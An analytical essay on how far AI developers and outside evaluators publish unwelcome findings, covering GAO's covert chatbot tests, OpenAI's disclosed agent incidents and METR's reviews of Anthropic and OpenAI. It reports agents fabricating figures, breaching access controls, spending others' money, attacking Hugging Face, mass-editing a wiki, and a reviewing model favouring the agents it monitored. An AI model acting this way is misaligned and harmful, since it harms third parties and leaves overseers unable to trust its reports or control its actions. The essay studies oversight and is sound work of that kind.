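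In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The centre went on testing models privately. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, gives several possible reasons. The order gave security officials more say over testing, because new models could carry out serious cyberattacks. Some officials saw a struggle over who would control the work. White House advisers had also warned that overzealous testing could slow the industry. But OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, wanted it to have more power and money, so the agency was not simply protecting companies from bad news.

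The halt was supposed to last while officials put the order into effect. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that five months later the centre still wasn't publishing its research. It had no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions.

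Because the centre has stopped publishing any assessments, favourable or unfavourable, readers can infer little about a particular model from the absence of one. But the halt makes them more dependent on developers' own reports. Security may justify withholding how testers got a model to misbehave, but it is a weaker reason for withholding whether they succeeded.

### The Government Accountability Office's tests

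Another part of the US government published such a finding while the centre was silent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Its report, dated 16 October, became public on 18 November. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that in less than 12 hours of testing, each system gave investigators information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO consulted experts and judged the plans largely viable. It withheld its investigators' requests and did not say which system had produced which plan.

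The report also printed the companies' replies. According to Associated Press' *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful material out of an AI system by lying about why they want it, but wrote that it could not verify the findings. It asked for more detail so that it could reproduce them. Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed to improvements since the tests.

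Anthropic argued that GAO had not measured how much the systems added to what a person could find without them. This is a serious gap, because a chatbot adds little danger if anyone could assemble the same plan with a search engine in the same time. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of the investigation. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO also accepted three of Anthropic's other points: the tests captured a single moment, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not support a ranking of the four systems.

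OpenAI objected that the report didn't always separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. It also reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and said that three had fallen short of its policies. GAO replied that ChatGPT had in the end supplied information that could be used in an attack. Both could be right, because a user who keeps trying can succeed even if few responses fail. If 1% of requests get past a system's safeguards and each request is an independent try, someone who makes 300 requests has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI said that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the requests behind all three responses, but only OpenAI had checked this.

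GAO was freer to publish than the testing centre. It works for Congress, so the White House could not tell it to stop, and it has no duty to help the AI industry grow. It was also used to embarrassing the people it tested. *Use of Covert Testing to Identify Security Vulnerabilities* (2007) shows that GAO had been running secret tests at Congress's request for years, usually to find weaknesses in government agencies. It didn't need the companies' permission because its investigators used accounts that any customer could have, whereas the centre tests models before release and relies on voluntary agreements with the developers.

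The GAO study still had something like a sponsor in Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested it. She wants Congress to pass AI safety laws and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, so an alarming result was more useful to her than a reassuring one. Her interest is not evidence that GAO slanted its findings, and GAO made them easier for readers to judge by printing the companies' objections. But Hassan chose the question, and asking whether AI can help an attacker is more likely to produce an alarming answer than asking how much it helps.

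Working without the companies also limited what GAO could learn. Two of the systems deleted parts of the investigators' chats, and GAO couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible. The companies' staff could probably have found out. GAO could test only products already on sale, and its report came out about half a year after the tests. By then, the version of ChatGPT it had tested was no longer current, as an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out in a comment quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026).

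## Which of their own findings AI developers publish

AI developers see far more than GAO's investigators could, including unreleased models, records of what their AI agents did in training, and data on how people use their products. The public usually learns about these only if a developer publishes the information or somebody leaks it. By several accounts, mostly from anonymous sources, developers have withheld some unwelcome findings. They have certainly published others, though most of the evidence for their openness comes from the companies.

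### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy, for example by replacing workers. Wired relied on four unnamed people, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). At least two members of the economic research team had reportedly left over the issue, including Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) describes a farewell message in which Cunningham told colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

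That message is the best evidence in the story, because it has a named author who was writing to people who knew the facts. But Wired got it from its unnamed sources, and it describes a general tension rather than a particular result that OpenAI refused to publish.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the departure in an internal message that Wired saw. He didn't think the company should avoid hard subjects, but wrote that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". A spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. This doesn't really answer the complaint, since a company can hire more economists and still be more selective about what they publish. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*,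 Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who had become known for political damage control.

Lehane is also central to *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026), an essay that the New York Times first ran on 30 April 2026 under another headline. Sun wrote that Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" research that could produce unflattering results. The research concerned AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the gap between cities and the countryside, ChatGPT's influence on career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Sun attributes this to "multiple sources" without naming or counting them. One unnamed employee recalled Lehane saying that OpenAI would not release anything about a problem until it had a solution. Lehane said on the record that he wanted the economists to inform policy rather than do "niche" academic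 research.

Sun mentions in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that the essay drew on more than 50 interviews. These covered AI and work in general, so we can't tell from that number how many people described the five projects. It is also unclear how far the projects had got. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, calls them "killed" and infers that OpenAI had produced long-run forecasts and kept them to itself, but Sun's wording doesn't go that far. If OpenAI never finished the studies, it had no findings to suppress, and the problem is its choice of research topics.

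OpenAI did publish on one of the five subjects. It promoted a paper that it called the largest study to date of how consumers use ChatGPT, which found that the gender gap was shrinking. One favourable paper is not enough to tell whether the company was willing to publish on the subject whatever the result, or was willing because the result was good.

Other former staff have described similar restrictions. Miles Brundage, who led policy research, said on leaving in October 2024 that so many people now reviewed OpenAI's publications that it was hard to publish on every topic he cared about. Fortune (2024) noted that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, over a safety paper she co-wrote that implicitly criticized the company. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay from the summer of 2025, quotes a former OpenAI policy researcher who found it "much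 harder" to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. That is nearly the rule Sun's source attributed to Lehane, and the researcher described it months before either news story appeared.

The accounts may not be independent, since the same few people could have spoken to all three writers. Still, OpenAI probably made it harder to publish bad economic news that came without a proposed remedy. The evidence that it suppressed any particular finding is weak.

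### Safety research that stays inside

Accounts of unpublished safety research are more mixed, and more of the sources are named. According to the essay on closed-door research, Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought most of its work on risks to human survival was published, but added that colleagues less inclined to ignore pressure might disagree. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety there, had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks.

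These accounts could all be true. French-Owen was mostly describing practical work on problems such as hate speech and self-harm, a much larger category than Gao's. Adler and Gao worked on different projects and may have had different managers, or one may have been more patient than the other.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers had to wait six months to publish "strategic" papers on generative AI and had to persuade several colleagues first. Former staff said the company was especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. Fear of helping competitors is a commercial reason to withhold good and bad results alike, but concern for Gemini's image is a reason to withhold only bad ones. Two Anthropic researchers, describing their own employer at different times, said that they and their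 colleagues were largely free to publish safety work, although not everything was worth the effort.

A company may also want to withhold successful safety research. The essay calls this "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives. A technique that makes a model more reliable is a selling point, and it would give its owner a head start if the law became stricter. A technique that works but costs too much to use could be embarrassing, because critics would ask why the company wasn't using it. The essay compares safety hoarding to the driverless car industry, where researchers who conducted interviews in 2025 found that companies treated crash data as a competitive advantage.

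Ordinary suppression hides a weakness in a company's model and makes the model look safer than it is, whereas hoarding a safeguard that works may lead outsiders to think the problem is harder to solve than it is. Hoarding also leaves other companies' models more dangerous than they need to be. The essay speculates about how much hoarding occurs, and suggests that lack of time and modest results probably explain most unpublished safety work.

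### What companies report when they release a model

A count of published reports can show how common an omission is, which anonymous accounts can't. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 later sources, of which 152 came entirely from outsiders. They scored each for how much detail it gave on seven subjects. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the test.

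The developers' own reporting averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations averaged 2.62. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the developers, because a release report scored 0 for any subject it skipped. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so papers that ignored a subject were unlikely to lower the outside average. If a quarter of release reports covered a subject thoroughly enough to score 3 and the rest ignored it, the reports would average 0.75, even though those that covered it were as good as any outside evaluation.

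The differences between subjects are more informative. The table compares the average scores for companies' release reports with those for outside evaluations of models from North American developers, which attracted the most outside attention.

| Subject | Companies' release reports | Outside evaluations | Number of outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 0.95 | 2.8 | 798 |
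| Bias and stereotypes | 0.74 | 2.8 | 267 |
| Unequal performance | 0.68 | 3.0 | 227 |
| Environmental costs | 0.57 | 2.5 | 86 |
| Financial costs | 0.51 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 2.5 | 88 |
| Labour of data workers and moderators | 0.12 | none | 0 |

Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a model can check whether it stereotypes people, but only the developer knows what the model cost to train, or how many people the company paid to label data and in which countries. If the company doesn't publish those facts, outsiders may have no estimate of them.

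The best evidence that developers deliberately withhold findings is that they report less about environmental impact than they used to. Reuel and colleagues' quarterly scores for this reporting imply an average of about 1.6 for models released in 2022 and 0.2 for those released in the first three quarters of 2025. An interviewee at one company explained that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Industry scored 0.57, against 1.50 for universities and 1.33 for nonprofits, which fits that explanation. OpenAI averaged 0.29 and Anthropic 0, but Meta averaged 2.75 and still gave full details for its 2025 models, so a large company can publish these figures if it wants to.

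The case is weaker for bias. Meta reported detailed bias results for its early models but only vague mentions for Llama 4, and another company interviewee said they downplayed bias "given the current political climate". However, companies scored higher on bias than nonprofits did, and the average score in the study's last quarter was higher than in most earlier quarters. The interviews were meant to illustrate the pattern rather than to measure how common each motive was.

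A low score also doesn't mean that a company is withholding results, since it may not have run the evaluations. One interviewee said that companies often run them only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures or are legally required. Reuel and colleagues left tests for dangers such as biological weapons out of their scores, so a developer could score low and still report those tests in full.

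### OpenAI's 19 incidents

The best evidence that developers publish unflattering findings is OpenAI's list of what it calls *misalignment* cases, in which its AI agents did something the company did not authorize and would not have wanted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 such cases by 16 October 2026.

In one case, a model looking for earnings figures for a California county used a digital key that someone had left exposed online. It still couldn't find the figures, so it made some up and attributed them to the source the user had asked for. Another model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, after repeatedly writing in its reasoning that this might be unethical. A third spent money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet to finish a task. The company disclosed these incidents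 involving its own systems, though they seem unlikely to help it sell agents.

OpenAI did not start publishing its own findings regularly until outsiders had exposed behaviour it had not disclosed. In July 2026 its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI published a report on the attack alongside an outside investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 4 September outside researchers revealed that they had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed its agents' part in this, and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

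OpenAI had known about the wiki. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, the company explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may be sincere, but a company that decides for itself what to disclose can describe most embarrassing events as not serious or new enough to report. OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

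The new rules appeared on 16 September with six more cases. By then, readers who knew that OpenAI had hidden one incident would have suspected it of hiding others if it had stayed silent. The list is therefore weaker evidence of voluntary openness than it would have been in June, but it is still good evidence about the incidents.

OpenAI's rules for publishing cases of AI misbehaviour also seem to differ from the rule that Lehane reportedly applied to economists. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI will now publish cases even if it hasn't fully fixed the behaviour. Kobie's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that any employee can propose a case and technical staff decide whether to publish it. If the reports about the economics team are right, OpenAI may be fairly open about an agent that steals a password and cautious about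 a forecast of job losses. A single judgement of OpenAI's transparency would then be wrong about at least one of these areas.

### Delays

Many of the 19 reports appeared months after the events, partly because OpenAI was slow to discover what had happened. All four of the cases it added in mid-October dated from June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September. This part of the delay reflects poor monitoring rather than concealment.

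The rest of the delay came after OpenAI discovered the incidents. Of the six cases published on 16 September, it had known about one for 38 days, another for 69 days and at least two for 114 days. Investigating a strange incident takes time, but IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI also conceded its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". OpenAI has since disclosed incidents faster. An incident of 6 October, in which a model that grades other models tried to upload fraudulent reports, was on the public list within ten days.

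Delay matters more when somebody else's system is involved. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is much harder to defend if OpenAI knew about the breach in June than if it discovered it late, in which case the fault lay mainly in its monitoring. A security risk can justify keeping a weakness from the public for a while, but it is a reason to tell the system's owner straight away.

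### Anthropic's unflattering results

Anthropic has also published unfavorable findings, though some were more damaging to the company than others. In October 2026, its researchers Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a screen for harmful material, a common safeguard, and still make the model trained on it misaligned. They demonstrated this on a small research model in a deliberate stress test, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's products have the fault. The result also supports what Anthropic has said for years, that AI is hard to make safe.

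An earlier experiment is better evidence of Anthropic publishing against its own interest. Sun describes how Anthropic's researchers compared junior engineers who relied on AI coding agents with others who didn't. Those who relied on agents didn't finish tasks much faster, and they showed less understanding of their work on a quiz afterwards. Anthropic sells coding agents, and a manager deciding whether to buy them would want to know both findings. In January 2026, Anthropic also published a paper showing that a small but growing share of users hand very personal decisions to Claude and often regret it.

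Saunders contrasts these papers with OpenAI's reported treatment of its economists, but points out that Anthropic's brand depends partly on publishing bad results. Anthropic also keeps some findings private, such as an internal employee survey that Saunders says became public in April only because someone leaked it. A few candid papers show that Anthropic will sometimes publish findings that could lose it customers, but they don't show how often it withholds them.

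### Has AI sped up Google DeepMind's research?

It is sometimes hard to tell which findings are unwelcome to a developer. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal index of model capabilities had been rising at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

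The statements may not contradict each other. The gains Kavukcuoglu had in mind could have come after the October figures. AI could also be doing much of the work without speeding up progress, if the work is getting harder. Suppose last year's progress took 100 units of work, and the same amount of progress takes 150 this year because researchers have already made the easy improvements. If staff do 100 units and AI does the other 50, progress continues at the same rate. Without AI, it would have been a third slower. The company could then truthfully report no speed-up and still call AI a major factor.

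Google has reasons to like both answers. The October answer reassures people worried that AI could improve itself faster than people can control it, and the November answer gives investors reason to think the company has a powerful new way to make better models. Neither is clearly an admission against interest, so neither should get the extra credibility such admissions deserve.

The October report deserves more weight because it included figures, but they leave many questions unanswered. A code change counts towards the 88% whether an engineer wrote half of it or only directed the AI that wrote it. The share could stay at 88% even if engineers spent 90% less time on each change. The capability index is the company's own, and outsiders can't check its explanation for Argon's score. DeepMind could make the next report more convincing by publishing the hours its staff spend per change and stating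 beforehand how far above the trend a model would have to score to count as a speed-up.

### Estimating the share withheld

Readers can't tell from a developer's published admissions what fraction of its bad news it publishes. OpenAI's 19 cases could be 19 out of 20 or 19 out of 2,000, and the list would look the same. OpenAI warns that the September reports were not a complete account and don't measure how often its models misbehave. It gives priority to new kinds of behaviour, so a familiar fault might never appear even if it recurred a thousand times. A single case can also cover many incidents. In one of the 19, a model had inserted unrelated instructions, including some to disregard its normal constraints, into 27 separate summaries.

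The number of cases also depends on how hard a company looks for them. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all of its evaluations and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It will probably find more cases even if its models behave no worse. A developer that did no monitoring would have no cases to disclose, so it could look like the safest in the industry.

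Outsiders can sometimes estimate the missing number with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a company has published 19 incidents, and outside researchers independently find ten, five of which are on the company's list. This suggests that the company has published about half of the incidents outsiders can find, and that there are about 38 in total. The method works only if outsiders are equally likely to find an incident whether or not it is on the list. For AI agents this is doubtful. Outsiders can find posts on a public wiki but not a misleading summary that never left the company's servers. Journalists are also more likely to report an incident that the company has kept quiet about, which would make its record look worse than it is.

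A better record would work like the preregistration of drug trials. Staff would add a dated entry whenever they began an evaluation or research project, or discovered an incident. The entry would stay in the record whether the company published the work, dropped it or kept it secret, and would give the reason for that decision. With such a record, outsiders could have seen whether OpenAI finished the five economic studies and how long it had known about the wiki.

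The record wouldn't have to be public. The essay on closed-door research proposes that outside auditors see all of a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement. These auditors could publish the number of entries, how many the company had disclosed and how many of the rest were unfavourable, without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a competitor. They would still miss whatever the company had never investigated. Staff might also hesitate to open an entry if they knew it would be counted, much as a minister has less reason to commission a study they can't delay.

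## The terms on which outside evaluators report on AI developers

An outside evaluator is a separate organization that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. It usually sees private information only after agreeing to limits on what it may publish. Those limits, the choice of questions and the source of funding all affect how much readers can learn from its report. Most of the well-documented cases involve METR, because it publishes its terms alongside its findings.

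### A survey with a missing answer

On 8 May 2026 METR published a review of one part of Anthropic's February risk report. In that part, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

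Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests to show where its limits were, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven said this was unlikely and five gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

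METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person was "clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been 15 noes and one missing answer.

The survey had more serious faults. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 40% gave the same answer as someone who put it at one in a thousand. Even if everyone had answered no, the survey couldn't have shown that the risk was very low. The wording may also have nudged people towards answering no, since one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

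Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other eleven had misread the question, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up could only lower the estimate. METR considered this a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had seen only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Evaluators who assess later models before release won't have months of public use to draw on.

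### Publishing both versions

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished reviews on 27 April. In the original review, METR assessed Anthropic's report as it then stood and found a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. In the updated one, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the report, mainly by acknowledging the missing answer, and found no such problem. METR published both and recommended that readers use the original.

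If METR had published only a review of the corrected report, the grade for presentation would have shown no faults. Reviewers in many fields show draft reviews to the people they are reviewing, who then fix the faults. This improves the report, but it also lets a developer overstate its case at little risk, since the worst outcome is a private correction. Publishing the original review makes the overstatement public. METR (2026) had done the same in March, when it reviewed both the 11 February and 3 March versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage by Opus 4.6.

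METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic kept a general right to block publication of the May review as well as a right to redact sensitive information. It used neither right. It also let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, which made the right to block publication less useful. If the review had never appeared, readers could have drawn a much stronger conclusion than if they had not known about it.

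METR said that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. Anthropic did not use its veto, which is some evidence of good faith. But METR had agreed with the company's main conclusion, so it is unknown whether Anthropic would have let METR publish the opposite conclusion.

### Access and payment at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, to investigate. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher did the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

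OpenAI paid no fee, but it gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. That is a lot for six days' work but well under 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR had raised in the previous six months. METR could also use this access only for the investigation, so it is unlikely to have made the report more favorable to OpenAI.

The free use did make the investigators dependent on OpenAI in another way. They had more than a thousand transcripts of agents' work, most of them far too long to read, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although it was one of the models under investigation. METR found that Sol often favoured the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that Sol had misled the investigators on purpose. An outside model might have had other faults, but it wouldn't have been reviewing its own behaviour.

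The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. They worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, including some they already had. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

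OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the extra visits. If it had kept to the original two days, the report would have relied on less than a quarter of the final set of transcripts, and the company under investigation would have chosen them. But the extra visits were OpenAI's decision. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the main model involved, although OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

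### The questions OpenAI allowed

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had publicly proposed the day before. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. This is useful to know, but a yes would also shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

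They agreed to leave out several other questions:

- Was the incident part of a broader pattern?
- Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances?
- How had training produced this behaviour, and how could OpenAI address it?
- Were OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes any good?

Someone estimating the danger from OpenAI's next model would probably care more about these questions than about most of the seven. Three people could hardly have answered them in six days, so the narrow scope may have been sensible. But because of it, the most thorough outside report on the incident could not judge OpenAI's safety practices either way.

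OpenAI published its own report the same day. At 37 pages, it was less than half as long as the outside report but covered a longer period. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI admitted it didn't know its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week afterwards, and that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. These admissions are embarrassing, and they concern a subject that the outside investigators had agreed not to address.

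OpenAI's report did not include any code or the instructions the company had given the agents. Its only example of the agents' messages was hypothetical, even though OpenAI staff had shown real ones at a conference three weeks earlier. The outside report quoted many of the real messages. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published and did not check it. Readers therefore had independent evidence of what the agents did, but had to rely on OpenAI's account of why its monitoring failed and whether it had fixed the problem.

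OpenAI later let a METR employee and a Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its agents. On 22 October, METR reported that they had found a number of new weaknesses.

### Thirty excerpts

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside report on the attack, but it had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and main terms of their work. The investigators could also tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they could not describe, and they reported that it had not.

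One restriction limited how much the investigators could quote from the models' written reasoning. Their private report to OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim excerpts, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, marking each paraphrase and noting where they weren't sure what the model had meant. This is honest, but readers can't check a paraphrase against the original, and the exact words matter most when the meaning is unclear.

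Limiting the number of excerpts rather than their content is odd, since an excerpt that gives away a secret does so whether it is one of 30 or one of 100. OpenAI might reply that a large collection reveals more about how it trains its models than any single excerpt does. That is a plausible reason to withhold thousands of excerpts, but a weaker reason to withhold 70.

OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrets, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They admitted that while working on the report they knew it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive claims. METR's earlier report on four AI companies contains a similar admission.

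This incentive can be strong even if nobody at the company makes a threat. Suppose each investigation leads to another invitation with probability *p*, and the work ends the first time no invitation comes. The expected number of further investigations is then *p* / (1 − *p*). If *p* is 90%, the evaluator can expect nine more investigations, and a blunt report that lowered *p* to 80% would reduce that number to four.

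An evaluator could therefore soften its tone for a good reason, because nine investigations probably protect the public better than four. But readers get a gentler report whatever the motive. The pollution auditors in Gujarat also needed their clients to invite them back, and an evaluator that refuses a fee removes only the financial reason for wanting to be invited back.

The admission helps readers, who can trust the report's facts while assuming that its tone is somewhat kinder than the investigators would otherwise have chosen. They can't tell how much kinder without an earlier draft to compare it with. An evaluator could solve this by leaving its first draft with a third party before the company comments on it.

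### Twice as fast, with the evidence removed

METR had much more time at Anthropic later in the year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there for just over eleven weeks, from August to October. That is roughly 140 working days, compared with at most 18 at OpenAI. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

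METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It was able to publish an analysis of Anthropic's index of model capabilities. That analysis gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of doing it gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

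METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

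METR saw much more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but could publish a smaller share of the important evidence. This may be a common problem with deep access, because the best evidence about how a company improves its models is also what its competitors would most like to have. An evaluator who tests a model from outside learns few secrets and can publish nearly everything.

METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. This makes the redactions matter more, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently but can't see all of it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the OpenAI incident, had made a similar argument before the assessment appeared. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring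 whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Without an established standard like those financial auditors use to check a company's accounts, AI evaluators mostly have to ask the public to trust their judgement.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the danger that concerned METR. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He could see the redacted evidence, so his agreement lends those conclusions some support, but only modest support because he shares Anthropic's interests.

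### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a review that shows why it helps to let an outsider read a developer's private report. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic had acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its own research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

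METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so it wasn't false, but a reader would be unlikely to guess from it that the estimate was so close to two, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher.

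In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. As in May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but disputed part of the case for it. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review too, and METR reported that it had described every redaction important to its own conclusions.

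### Pledges and negotiations

Both companies had promised evaluators more freedom than this in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

In October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been asking for significant control over what the evaluators could publish. The companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to these sources. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

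Anthropic replied that the description was not accurate for *all* of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

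These replies are consistent with most of what Reuters reported. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports. OpenAI's reply described its current position, which may have changed since 5 October. The sources may have had their own reasons to talk, since public pressure would help evaluators in a negotiation. Still, the story probably describes an opening position that at least one company later softened.

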